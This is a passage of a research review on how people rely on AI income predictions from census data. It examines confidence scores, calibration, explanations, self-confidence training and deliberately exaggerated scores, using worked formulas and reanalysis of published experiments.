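In the Adult data, about three times as many people fall below the income line as above it. If a model is calibrated on that mix, its predictions with 80% confidence will be right 80% of the time. But if researchers draw equal numbers at random from above and below the line, "below" predictions with 80% confidence will be right only about 56% of the time, and "above" predictions with the same confidence about 93% of the time. The distortion in the real experiment may have been smaller, because the researchers also chose cases to keep the AI's overall accuracy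 representative. But their published plot covers 100 census cases, not specifically the 50 that participants saw, so it is unclear how well calibrated the displayed probabilities were for those 50.

### Adding explanations to a confidence score

Designers can usually show a confidence score with little extra work, because most models already produce one. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that explanations should therefore have to improve on a display that already includes the score. They also argue that the goal should be complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. They list the 2020 income study among earlier experiments that missed this goal, since people with the model's help were right 73% of the time and the model alone 75%.

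In their text-based experiments, participants on Mechanical Turk judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions). They also corrected the review model's confidence scores after training because the raw scores were poorly calibrated.

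Each task had about 100 participants per condition. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence score. The remaining groups saw the answer and the score with one of several explanations:

- highlighted words or a written argument supporting the AI's answer;
- support for both the AI's answer and the next most likely one;
- an "adaptive" mixture, which explained only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and both answers when it was low.

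For the reviews, software chose the highlights using LIME, which Chen and colleagues later used for income predictions. Some participants instead saw phrases one of the researchers had picked by hand, to test whether better explanations would help. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves because they knew of no software that could write reasonable ones.

The payments gave participants a reason to try to beat the AI. People judging reviews earned five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents for getting more than 90% right or a dollar for more than 95%. Someone who copied the AI would get 84% right and miss both bonuses.

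On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different (p = .24). Explanations also made no significant difference on the book reviews (p = .22) or the logic questions (p = .64). Neither adaptive explanations nor explanations chosen by a person did better.

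The beer result was not statistically significant, but people's scores varied little, with a standard deviation of five or six points, so a gain from explanations of more than about one percentage point is unlikely. The researchers had no group that saw the AI's answer without a confidence score, so they could not say how much the confidence score contributed.

People who saw an explanation of the AI's answer tended to be more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes there obvious and may have learned to rely on it less.

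For the beer reviews, most of the AI's errors already had low confidence scores. The researchers set the adaptive threshold at 89.2%, which split the 50 cases evenly, and the AI was wrong on seven of the 25 cases below it and one of the 25 above it. The adaptive explanations reduced agreement with the AI on low-confidence cases, as intended, but people who doubt an answer still have to find the right one themselves.

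Participants liked the explanations more than the results justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of people with hand-picked adaptive explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only the confidence score. Similarly, when Le and colleagues explained confidence scores in the income task, people were significantly more satisfied with graphs than with tables (p < .001), but graphs did not significantly improve their understanding of the model's confidence.

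These text tasks are only a partial guide to income predictions. Highlights can lead a reader to skip the rest of a review, as some of Chen and colleagues' participants said they did with biographies. An income profile is a short table that people can read in seconds, so attribution bars are less likely to distract them from the facts, but also save them less reading.

### Confidence scores and attributions on census data

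In an experiment by Weerts and colleagues on the Adult data, adding bars of Shapley feature attributions to a confidence score barely changed students' accuracy. This is the closest test of whether adding attributions to a score helps, and its result is consistent with the text experiments.

The study's results apply only to predictions of a high income. Students always saw the bars second, so the small rise in accuracy could be due as much to a second look at the case as to the bars. No group saw the bars without the score, or the prediction alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the score helped.

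The researchers did not report correcting the confidence scores of their random forest. They describe the students' heavy reliance on the score as potentially alarming, because raw scores are often poorly calibrated. If the score was misleading, feature-attribution bars that summed to the same output could not have corrected it.

Papantonis and Belle also studied uncertainty estimates and explanations together, and examined people's understanding and trust as well as their reliance. To separate the effects of the score and the bars on accuracy, an experiment would have to test each alone, both together and neither. If adding the bars to the score changes accuracy as little as adding the score to the prediction did in the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues, each group would need more than 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

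## Why can people follow the AI more selectively and still be no more accurate?

When a person and an AI both choose between two answers, following the AI more often can change the result only on cases where they disagree. In each disagreement, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right in barely more than half of the disagreements, switching to its answer gains about as many correct answers as it loses. A confidence score can therefore greatly change when people follow the AI without making them much more accurate, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. To gain more, people need to know something the AI doesn't and have a fair idea of when their own judgement is good.

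### What a change in switching is worth

Let d be the share of cases on which the person and the AI disagree, s the share of those disagreements in which the person switches, and q the share in which the AI is right. A person ends up right in a disagreement either by switching when the AI is right or by staying put when it is wrong:

accuracy on disagreements = s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

Each extra switch gains a correct answer with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q. If the switch rate changes by Δs, then over all cases:

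change in accuracy = d × Δs × (2q − 1)

The formula follows from the definitions and does not appear in the 2020 paper. It assumes that the extra switches are spread evenly over the disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong. This is reasonable for cases with the same confidence score, because people cannot use the score to tell which of those predictions are right.

Two invented groups of cases show how the formula works. People who see the AI's confidence score switch more often in the first group, where the AI is very confident, and less often in the second, where its confidence is close to 50%.

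| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate (d) | 10% | 45% |
| AI right in disagreements (q) | 85% | 52% |
| Change in switching (Δs) | +30 points | −10 points |
| Calculation | 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.45 × (−0.1) × 0.04 |
| Change in accuracy | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |

People in this example trust the AI more when it is confident and less when it is not, as a designer would want. But if the AI is confident in half of all cases, people's accuracy rises by only about one percentage point, or less than one extra correct answer in 40 trials. An experiment the size of the 2020 study would almost certainly miss a gain that small.

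The formula has a simpler form. In d × (2q − 1), the share of cases on which only the person is right is subtracted from the share on which only the AI is right. This difference equals the AI's accuracy minus the accuracy of the person's first guesses, so:

change in accuracy = Δs × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy alone)

The AI is seven points more accurate than the person when its confidence is high and 1.8 points more accurate when its confidence is low. Switching to the AI's answer less often in low-confidence cases therefore lowers accuracy slightly, even though it looks like good trust calibration. It would raise accuracy only if people were more accurate than the AI in those cases.

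### People and the model found the same cases hard

Zhang and colleagues found that people were less accurate than the model at every level of the model's confidence. They had expected people to do better than the model where its confidence was low, and to improve the joint result by relying on themselves there, but the gap only narrowed. On high-confidence cases, the model had a clear advantage, but people seldom disagreed with it, so there were few answers to correct.

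The researchers suggest that people and the model had similar "error boundaries", meaning that people were likely to err where the model was. This is plausible for income predictions. A 50-year-old married manager with a degree is an easy case for anyone, while a married manager with little education who works short hours is hard for both people and the model.

Shared errors also limit how accurate the person and the AI can be together. Suppose a person is right on 65% of cases and the AI on 75%, as in the 2020 experiment. The table compares two extreme possibilities for 100 cases.

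| | Errors unrelated | Person wrong whenever AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48.75 | 65 |
| Only the AI right | 26.25 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 16.25 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 8.75 | 25 |
| Accuracy if the right party always prevails | 91.25% | 75% |

If the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, someone who always knew which of the two to believe could reach 91% accuracy. If the person also makes every one of the AI's errors, even perfect judgment cannot beat the AI alone. The AI is ten points more accurate than the person in both columns, so raising the rate of switching to its answer by ten points, evenly across disagreements, would add one point of accuracy in each. Only a person who can tell when the AI is wrong can benefit from the 16 cases in the first column that only the person gets right.

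The experiment's design probably made the participants and the model more alike. Participants learned about incomes partly from the "chance" column, which the researchers calculated from the model's training data, and the full model used the same eight attributes as the participants.

#### Hiding marital status from the model

In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, half the participants worked with a model that did not use marital status, the most important attribute. The researchers told them that the model did not consider it, and labelled that row of the profile "extra information for you".

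Giving people one additional attribute made no detectable difference to how often they switched to the model's answer (F(1,64) = 0.07, p = .79). Showing the model's confidence did not improve final answers in these groups either. The researchers suggest that the additional attribute may not have given people enough of an advantage.

On held-out data, the full model was right 84% of the time and the model without marital status 83%, probably because attributes such as age and sex carry much of the same information. A participant who used marital status as well as the full model did could therefore have improved on the weaker model by only about one percentage point on ordinary cases. The possible gain may have been larger in the selected trials, which contained more doubtful cases, but participants would still have had to work out how much weight to give marital status. Because the experiment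 did not give people a large advantage, it provides little evidence about experts who have one.

### Estimating each person's chance of being right

The AI's confidence score covers only one side of a disagreement. Suppose that the AI has a calibrated score of 80%, that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that the person is right on 65% of such cases. The AI is then right in:

q = (0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.20) = 68%

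of their disagreements. If the person is right on 90% of such cases, q falls to 31%. The same score of 80% is a good reason for the first person to switch and a poor reason for the second.

Ma and colleagues built their 2023 experiment on this idea. They did not ask people how likely they were to be right, because in a small side study people's stated confidence had been statistically unrelated to their accuracy. Instead, their software estimated it in four steps:

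1. The person judged 20 income profiles without help.
2. The software fitted a decision tree to those answers and turned it into if-then rules, such as "if married and educated for more than 12 years, then above".
3. The person corrected the rules to match how they thought they had decided.
4. For each new profile, the software found the ten most similar people in the training data, whose true incomes it knew. It used the rules to predict what the person would have answered for each one and counted how often that answer would have been right.

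Closer matches counted for more. The weight of a match was w = 2 / (2 + distance), and the estimate was the average over the ten matches of:

w × (1 if the predicted answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × 50%

If all ten matches are at a distance of 0.5, each has a weight of 0.8. If the rules give the right answer for eight of them, the person's estimated chance of being right is 74%, not 80%, because the formula pulls uncertain evidence towards 50%. If the AI's confidence score is 65%, the software then favours the person.

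#### How well the estimates worked

The researchers tested the method on 30 people, who judged another 20 profiles without AI help. The edited rules predicted 80.7% of their answers and the unedited rules 77.5%, a difference that was not significant. A person's average estimated chance of being correct correlated moderately with their actual accuracy (r = 0.48, p < .01). That correlation compares people with each other, so it does not show that the software could identify which profiles a given person would get wrong.

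A second test, more relevant to this question, looked at cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. The software's comparison picked the correct one 76.4% of the time. A rule that used only the AI's confidence, favouring the AI whenever its score was above 70%, did so 66.7% of the time. The difference was significant (p < .05), though the researchers described it as not very large.

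The formula for switching explains why an improvement of almost ten points brings a much smaller gain in accuracy. In the main experiment, people working alone were right on about 80% of the cases that the AI got right and, by subtraction, on about half of those it got wrong. Either the person or the AI, but not both, was therefore right in roughly 30% of cases. Siding with whichever was right in 9.7% more of those cases would add 2.9 points of accuracy, even if people always followed the AI.

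#### The main experiment

Ma and colleagues then recruited 300 people with university degrees and kept 289 valid responses. Participants judged 20 profiles alone, edited their rules, and judged 20 more in one of five conditions. The AI was right on 14 of the second 20.

| Condition | What people saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | No AI | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | The AI's answer and its confidence score | 72.0% |
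| Direct display | The AI's answer and both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | The AI's answer, but only after a first guess if the person's estimated chance was higher | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | LIME attributions, with the AI's answer hidden if the person's estimated chance was higher | 75.4% |

The confidence score alone did not improve accuracy. People were slightly more accurate than the AI, which was right 70% of the time, so following it more often could help only if they chose the right cases. The score made people agree with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

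The other three displays did better than the confidence score, but only the adaptive workflow's advantage was statistically significant (p = .027, against p = .078 for each of the other two). The gains came from cases where the AI was wrong, in which people agreed with it less often in the adaptive workflow (p = .017) and adaptive recommendation (p < .001) conditions than with the confidence score alone. When the AI was right, agreement did not differ significantly. The researchers describe the overall improvement as modest, which they attribute to the small number of cases that only the person or only the AI could get right.

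The gains of three to five points are a little larger than the 2.9 points expected from better estimates, so the estimates may not be the whole explanation. In the adaptive workflow, some people had to think before seeing the AI's answer, and this can reduce reliance on an AI whether or not the timing is right. The experiment had no group that always gave a first guess, which would have separated the two effects. The AI was also wrong on only six cases, and everybody saw the same six, so the results could depend on a few unusual profiles.

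Many people with the direct display did not use the estimates as intended. Nineteen of the 59 said they followed whichever of the two, themselves or the AI, had the higher estimated chance of being right, while 15 ignored the numbers. Fourteen doubted that software could judge their ability. The adaptive recommendation condition often hid the AI's answer, and some people seem to have become sceptical of the AI in general. People in this condition were less accurate than people with the confidence score when the AI had low confidence but was right (p = .032).

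### Improving people's confidence in themselves

Instead of estimating people's ability for them, researchers can teach people to judge it themselves. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three studies with the Adult data. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 test cases, and its confidence scores were calibrated.

They measured self-confidence calibration with the expected calibration error, which compares how sure people say they are with how often they are right. The calculation sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

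ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose someone gives ten answers with 60% confidence and gets six right, then gives ten with 90% confidence and gets seven right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 20 points, so the average error is 10 points. An error of zero would mean that confidence matched accuracy in both groups.

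In the first study, 94 people gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. Fifty of them also saw the AI's confidence, which did not significantly improve their accuracy or the calibration of their self-confidence. People with a larger calibration error showed more underreliance (ρ = 0.40, p < .001) and more overreliance (ρ = 0.34, p < .01). These correlations do not prove that poor self-knowledge caused poor reliance, because people who know little about incomes tend to have both larger calibration errors and more wrong final answers, and the study's reliance measures count wrong final answers regardless of the first answer.

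The second study compared ways of improving self-confidence without any AI. The researchers divided 241 people into four groups:

- One group had to name attributes that favoured the opposite answer and give the likeliest reason why they might be wrong.
- Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer, with 200 coins worth a dollar.
- A third practised on 20 extra profiles, learned after each one whether they had been right, too confident or not confident enough, and then saw a summary.
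- A control group had no help.

Arguing for the opposite answer and practising with feedback both reduced the calibration error, but betting did not. All three intervention groups were more accurate than the control group. People in the control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two groups with improved calibration did, so asking people whether they are well calibrated is of little use.

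#### What better self-confidence changed

For the third study, the researchers chose practice with feedback because arguing for the opposite answer had been tiring and less popular. Of 117 participants, 57 had the practice session and 60 did not. They all then gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with its confidence score, and made a final choice.

The session reduced the calibration error, and its participants relied on the AI more selectively. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever side had the higher confidence, although they did not switch more or less often overall. Their final answers were more accurate than the other group's, and their underreliance was lower. Neither their overreliance nor their accuracy on cases where they had first disagreed with the AI changed significantly.

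Accuracy on disagreements is the most relevant measure of whether people chose the right side, so the gain probably came mostly from better first answers. People who had practised were right on 78% of cases before seeing any advice, compared with 75% for the AI, and seeing the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. The group without the session had only a few demonstration cases, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of learning about oneself from that of 20 extra lessons about incomes. Better first answers would also lower underreliance as the researchers measured it, even if people used advice in the same way.

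Following the more confident side reduced errors when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but increased them when the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The second group made up seven of the 20 cases if the mix was the same as in the first study. Such cases are common even with a perfectly calibrated AI, which should be right six times in ten when its confidence is 60%, so someone who treats a low score as a sign that the AI is wrong will reject many correct answers.

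### Self-confidence that drifts towards the AI's

Showing a confidence score may also distort people's own confidence, which they need to compare with the score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to judge 120 profiles from the Adult data in three stages of 40. They worked alone in the first stage, saw an AI's answers and confidence scores in the second, and worked alone again in the third. In every stage they stated their own confidence before seeing anything from the AI.

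The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases in the second stage, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. The gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations in the second stage, and was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller in the third, when people no longer had the AI. People's own accuracy did not change significantly between stages.

The 270 people were split evenly into six groups. Half learned after each case whether they had been right, and this weakened the effect. Without feedback, the distance was still 0.41 standard deviations smaller in the third stage than in the first, but with feedback the two stages no longer differed significantly. The researchers also had the AI either advise the person, act as a partner whose answer won if it was more confident, or make the decision while the person watched. The AI's role had no significant effect on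 the drift, so even watching an AI report its confidence may be enough to cause it.

The drift worsened most people's calibration. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took them further from their true accuracy, which averaged 64%. Another 25 were more confident than the AI, and the drift would have improved their calibration. The correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy was weak at the start (r = 0.17) and close to zero in the later stages.

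If a person is right 64% of the time, an AI has a calibrated confidence score of 80%, and their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements. But a person who has come to feel 80% sure will consider the AI no more reliable than themselves and may keep their own answer. Among the 90 people whom the AI advised, those with larger calibration errors showed more underreliance (r = 0.34, p = .001), slightly less overreliance (r = −0.23, p = .027), and lower final accuracy (r = −0.22, p = .042). These are correlations between people, so differences in ability may explain part of them.

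Li and colleagues also reported that the advised people's first and final answers both matched the AI's in 69% of cases. In 19%, people disagreed at first and then switched, and in 12% their final answer differed from the AI's. If nobody moved away from an AI answer they had first agreed with, people switched in about 62% of disagreements. The AI was 16 points more accurate than people alone, so raising that switching rate by ten points would have added about 1.6 points of accuracy. Underreliance therefore reduced accuracy more here than in the 2020 experiment, where the AI was ten points more accurate than people alone.

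The experiment had no group that went through the three stages without seeing the AI's confidence. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so anything that made them more confident, including practice, would also have moved them closer to 80%. The researchers acknowledge this problem and point out that some people who began above the AI's confidence became less confident, but unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway.

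### Telling people where the model tends to fail

People might choose better when to follow the model if they knew which kinds of case it gets wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) with 272 participants, who judged whether people in a 2018 census survey of California earned more than $80,000.

The model was a random forest that was right 80% of the time on new cases. The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict from a person's attributes whether the forest's answer would be right. The tree sorted similar people into groups, and the researchers calculated how often the forest had been right for each group. Some participants saw this number as the "AI's accuracy for similar individuals" next to the forest's overall accuracy. Others saw the forest's confidence score.

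Participants practised on 10 cases and then judged 40, learning after each whether they were right. The forest was wrong on eight of the 40. Both displays gave a useful warning on four of these errors by showing a number below 80%, but misled participants on the other four by showing a number above 80%.

The table shows each group's accuracy and its odds of following the AI relative to people who saw only the prediction. These relative odds are the exponentiated values of the published regression coefficients.

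| What people saw | Accuracy | Odds of following when AI right | When AI wrong, number high | When AI wrong, number low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

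Both case-by-case numbers made people more selective. People followed the AI more when it was right. When it was wrong, they followed it less if the number was low but more if the number was high. These last two effects cancelled out, so neither number significantly changed how often people followed the AI over all eight mistakes.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that information about the model's strengths and weaknesses calibrates trust slightly better than a confidence score, but the evidence for this is weak. The odds of following a confidently wrong prediction rose less with the accuracy figure for similar people than with the confidence score (1.9 against 2.8), but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Accuracy was one point higher with the confidence score, which is also well within chance.

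The gains over working alone were significant for both groups, but an overall test of the five groups fell just short of significance (F(4,267) = 2.26). The group without AI also came from a separate batch. The confidence score added 3.5 points over the prediction alone, which is barely significant by a rough calculation from the published figures (p ≈ .04). The accuracy figure for similar people added 2.5 points (p ≈ .15).

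The group with the confidence score averaged 82.5% accuracy, higher than both the AI's 80% and the 78% of people working alone. Switching to the AI's answer at the same rate in every case could not have taken people past 80%, so this group seems to have gained by choosing when to follow the AI. Selective reliance can improve accuracy on income predictions when the scores flag some of the AI's mistakes and people know enough to answer those cases themselves.

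The experiment was a weak test of the difference between the two displays. The researchers picked cases where the confidence score and the accuracy figure for similar people fell on the same side of 80%, so the accuracy figure could not reveal a mistake that the confidence score missed. The tree was also only 66% accurate at classifying the forest's answers as right or wrong. It learned from the forest's training data, on which the forest was right 90% of the time, so it may have missed weaknesses that appear only with new people.

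Participants also never saw what made a group of cases difficult. The researchers considered showing the path through the tree but decided it would overwhelm people. Reading that the model is right 70% of the time "for similar individuals" gives someone a second percentage to consider alongside the prediction. If they instead read that the model is often wrong about self-employed people with irregular hours, to take an invented example, they could ask whether their own knowledge of that kind of work would help them predict better than the model.

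## What happens when the confidence score is inaccurate?

People tend to take a confidence score at face value, so an inaccurate one leads them to follow wrong predictions or reject correct ones. If they learn the right answer after every case, they can adapt to a score that is always too high or too low. Some researchers argue that a slightly exaggerated score can help, because people otherwise give good advice too little weight. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as recognising cities or solving puzzles, so the size of these effects may differ for income predictions.

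### How a bad score misleads someone who follows it

Suppose a person is right on 70% of some group of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. When the two disagree, the person should switch to the model's answer only if the model is right on more than 70% of those cases. But the person sees only the score, and switches whenever it is above 70%.

| Model | Score shown | How often the model is right | What the person does | Person right in disagreements | With the better choice |
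|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 80% | Switches | 63% | 63% |
| Overconfident | 90% | 60% | Switches | 39% | 61% |
| Underconfident | 60% | 80% | Keeps own answer | 37% | 63% |

The overconfident model causes overreliance, and the underconfident model causes underreliance. In this example, the two models are about equally harmful, even though the underconfident one is much more accurate.

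Engineers can often correct a score after training, using cases with known answers that were left out of training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts the model's raw score into a probability. Isotonic regression fits a staircase, which never falls as the raw score rises, to the observed frequencies. Both methods, like the uncertainty figures that Marusich and colleagues built, depend on known answers and on new cases resembling the old ones.

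The income experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues used calibrated scores, so they show the effects of confidence scores only when those scores are calibrated.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Two online experiments tested the effect of inaccurate confidence scores using photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants named the city, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. They practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, and people working alone were right on 65%. The AI's confidence scores averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in a third.

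In the first experiment, participants got no feedback and found it hard to tell when a score was inaccurate, so most assumed that it was accurate. People with the overconfident AI accepted more of its wrong answers, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct ones. Both groups gained less accuracy from the advice than the group with calibrated scores.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice photographs whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. Most people now recognised the problem, but their decisions did not improve. Warned participants with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers than people who had no warning (p = .006) but rejected more correct ones (p = .003), and their gain in accuracy was about the same (p = .62). Advice raised accuracy by 12.5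 percentage points when the scores were calibrated, 8.0 when they were too high and 7.0 when they were too low.

People with either miscalibrated AI came to trust its predictions less, as well as its scores, although the predictions were as accurate as in the calibrated group. The warning seems to have caused this, and its wording may have contributed. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was only ten. Participants who took the example literally would have discounted the scores too much.

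Fregosi and colleagues labelled an AI's confidence as high, medium or low instead of giving a percentage. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, and then saw the AI's answer with its confidence label. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the label fitted the answer (high and right, or low and wrong) and by only 2 points where it did not.

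That contrast is partly built into the design, because even a perfectly calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong. By sorting single answers into "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", the researchers compared puzzles where the label happened to point to the right choice with puzzles where it pointed to the wrong one. The result is good evidence that people follow such labels, but weaker evidence of how much a badly calibrated model would hurt their performance overall.

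In this experiment, low confidence in correct answers did the most harm. On the researchers' odds-based measure, people were about 12 times as likely to reject correct advice when it was labeled low confidence rather than high. They were about three times as likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice when the advice was labeled high confidence rather than low. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved only about 26% of the puzzles, so they seldom had a correct answer to give up and could often gain one from the advice.

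### A few confidently wrong answers

Miscalibration can also have lasting effects. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 quiz questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions because people had looked up the answers to real ones.

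One group saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones with confidence scores of 70% to 100%, then 45 more ordinary ones. A control group saw only ordinary answers. The first group bet an average of 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the control group (p < .0001), and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% (p = .03). After the five wrong answers, the first group earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with about 5.2 in the control group.

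A third group saw five correct answers with confidence scores of 10% to 40% instead of the confidently wrong ones. Their bets fell less, but they earned nearly as little, 4.2 cents per question.

The researchers also varied the length of the confidently wrong run.

| Confidently wrong answers | Earnings from the 19th question on | Judged correctly up to question 40 | Judged correctly after question 40 |
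|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 72% | 84% |

A single bad answer had no significant effect on people's bets (p = .24). After longer runs of them, people's judgements recovered somewhat towards the end, but their bets stayed about as low as before.

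The ordinary answers may have made the shock worse, because their scores separated right from wrong unusually well. The AI was right on 70% of them, with scores between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. An ordinary answer with a score above 55% was therefore always right, whereas a calibrated model would be wrong on four in ten answers scored at 60%. Accepting every answer with a score above 45% would have given the right judgement 91% of the time, about as often as the control group. The five confidently wrong answers were the first exceptions to the rule that a high score meant a right answer. Someone who predicts incomes with a calibrated model sees confident mistakes from the start, and would probably react less strongly to a few more.

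### Learning to correct a score

People can adapt to an inaccurate score if it is wrong in a consistent way and they get feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were actually equally common, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of the 50 trials whether their judgement had been correct.

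Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence score. A standard score above 50% meant that the AI was more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold was about 75% for overconfident scores and about 25% for underconfident scores. In the "reverse" condition, a high score meant that the AI was probably wrong.

| Scores | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
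| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reverse | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with overconfident or underconfident scores judged the AI as well as people with standard scores. But with reverse scores, 44% of participants never learned the pattern (60% accuracy or less over the last 20 trials), compared with under 15% in the other conditions.

Li and Steyvers described the learning with a simple model. Let c be the score on the screen and v the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right:

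log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score literally. At the start, the fitted averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a typical beginner thought the AI was right about 65% of the time when its score was 50%.

After each trial, both numbers move in proportion to the person's error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus v. A beginner with the average values who sees a score of 70% will estimate a 77% chance that the AI is right. If the AI is wrong, the error is −0.77. With an invented learning rate of 0.18, b drops to 0.46 and w to 0.57, and the person will read the next score of 70% as a 72% chance. After many such corrections, someone using the overconfident AI would learn that a score of 70% is a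 bad sign.

Feedback may explain why these participants adapted when people with the city photographs mostly did not notice a problem. The scores were also extremely informative, since an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Scores for income predictions are much less informative. With calibrated scores that average 75%, as in Zhang and colleagues' trials, even someone who used the scores perfectly could judge correctly only about 75% of the time whether the model was right. People would need many more cases to notice that such a score was ten points too high, and a lender would wait months or years to learn whether a loan had gone bad.

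### Exaggerating the score on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a score can be more useful if it overstates the AI's confidence. They began by observing that people often ignore advice. In their first round, participants judged 32 cases, saw advice that was right about 80% of the time, and could then revise their answers. Participants changed their responses in only about half of the cases, even counting small changes in how sure they were.

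The four tasks in the round were dating paintings, recognising US cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes from census profiles. The "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence scores were roughly calibrated. On the census task, people were right 70.1% of the time before seeing the advice and 73.6% after, while the advice was right 78.1% of the time.

The researchers trained small neural networks on these responses to predict when a person would revise an answer and by how much. They then searched for the distortion of the score that would lead to the best final answers, using this formula:

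shown score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α × A + β)))

A is the log-odds of the AI's predicted answer. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the score unchanged. Raising β to 1 turns a score of 55% into 77% and a score of 80% into 92%. The AI's answer stays the same, and more confident predictions still get higher scores. The best-fitting β was large, which suggests that people barely respond to a score until it reaches a certain level.

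The researchers recruited 50 new people for each task and randomly assigned them to see either the original or the exaggerated scores. They report that accuracy improved more with exaggerated scores on "nearly all tasks", and that the gains were larger for paintings and cities than for sarcasm and census incomes. They plot the census result but don't state its size. About 25 people per group is too few to measure a small gain on incomes reliably.

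There was also less to gain on the census task. The same distortion applies to everyone's scores, so it mostly makes people follow the advice more often. Always following it would have raised accuracy on incomes from 73.6% to 78.1%, a gain of 4.5 points. On the paintings, the advice was right 90.1% of the time and people reached 75.5% after seeing it, so the possible gain was 14.6 points. In a further test on the paintings, giving every answer the same high score improved accuracy about as much as exaggerating the scores did, which suggests that the extra push to follow the advice mattered more than the information in the score.

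The obvious objection is that the exaggerated score is false. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that "the AI can mislead the user" in their experiments and write that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use. They defend the exaggeration as a nudge, since people may not understand what a score of 70% means anyway. The nudge helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and the person trusts it too little. If people already follow the AI too often, exaggeration will add to their mistakes.

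An inaccurate score is also hard to use for decisions in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In the income task, a wrong "above" is as bad as a wrong "below", so it matters only whether the score is above or below 50%. But a lender who requires at least a 90% chance of repayment would approve a loan displayed as 92% even if the true chance were 80%, and one in five such borrowers would default. Fregosi and colleagues raise a related concern about transparency and overreliance in settings where people must answer for their decisions.

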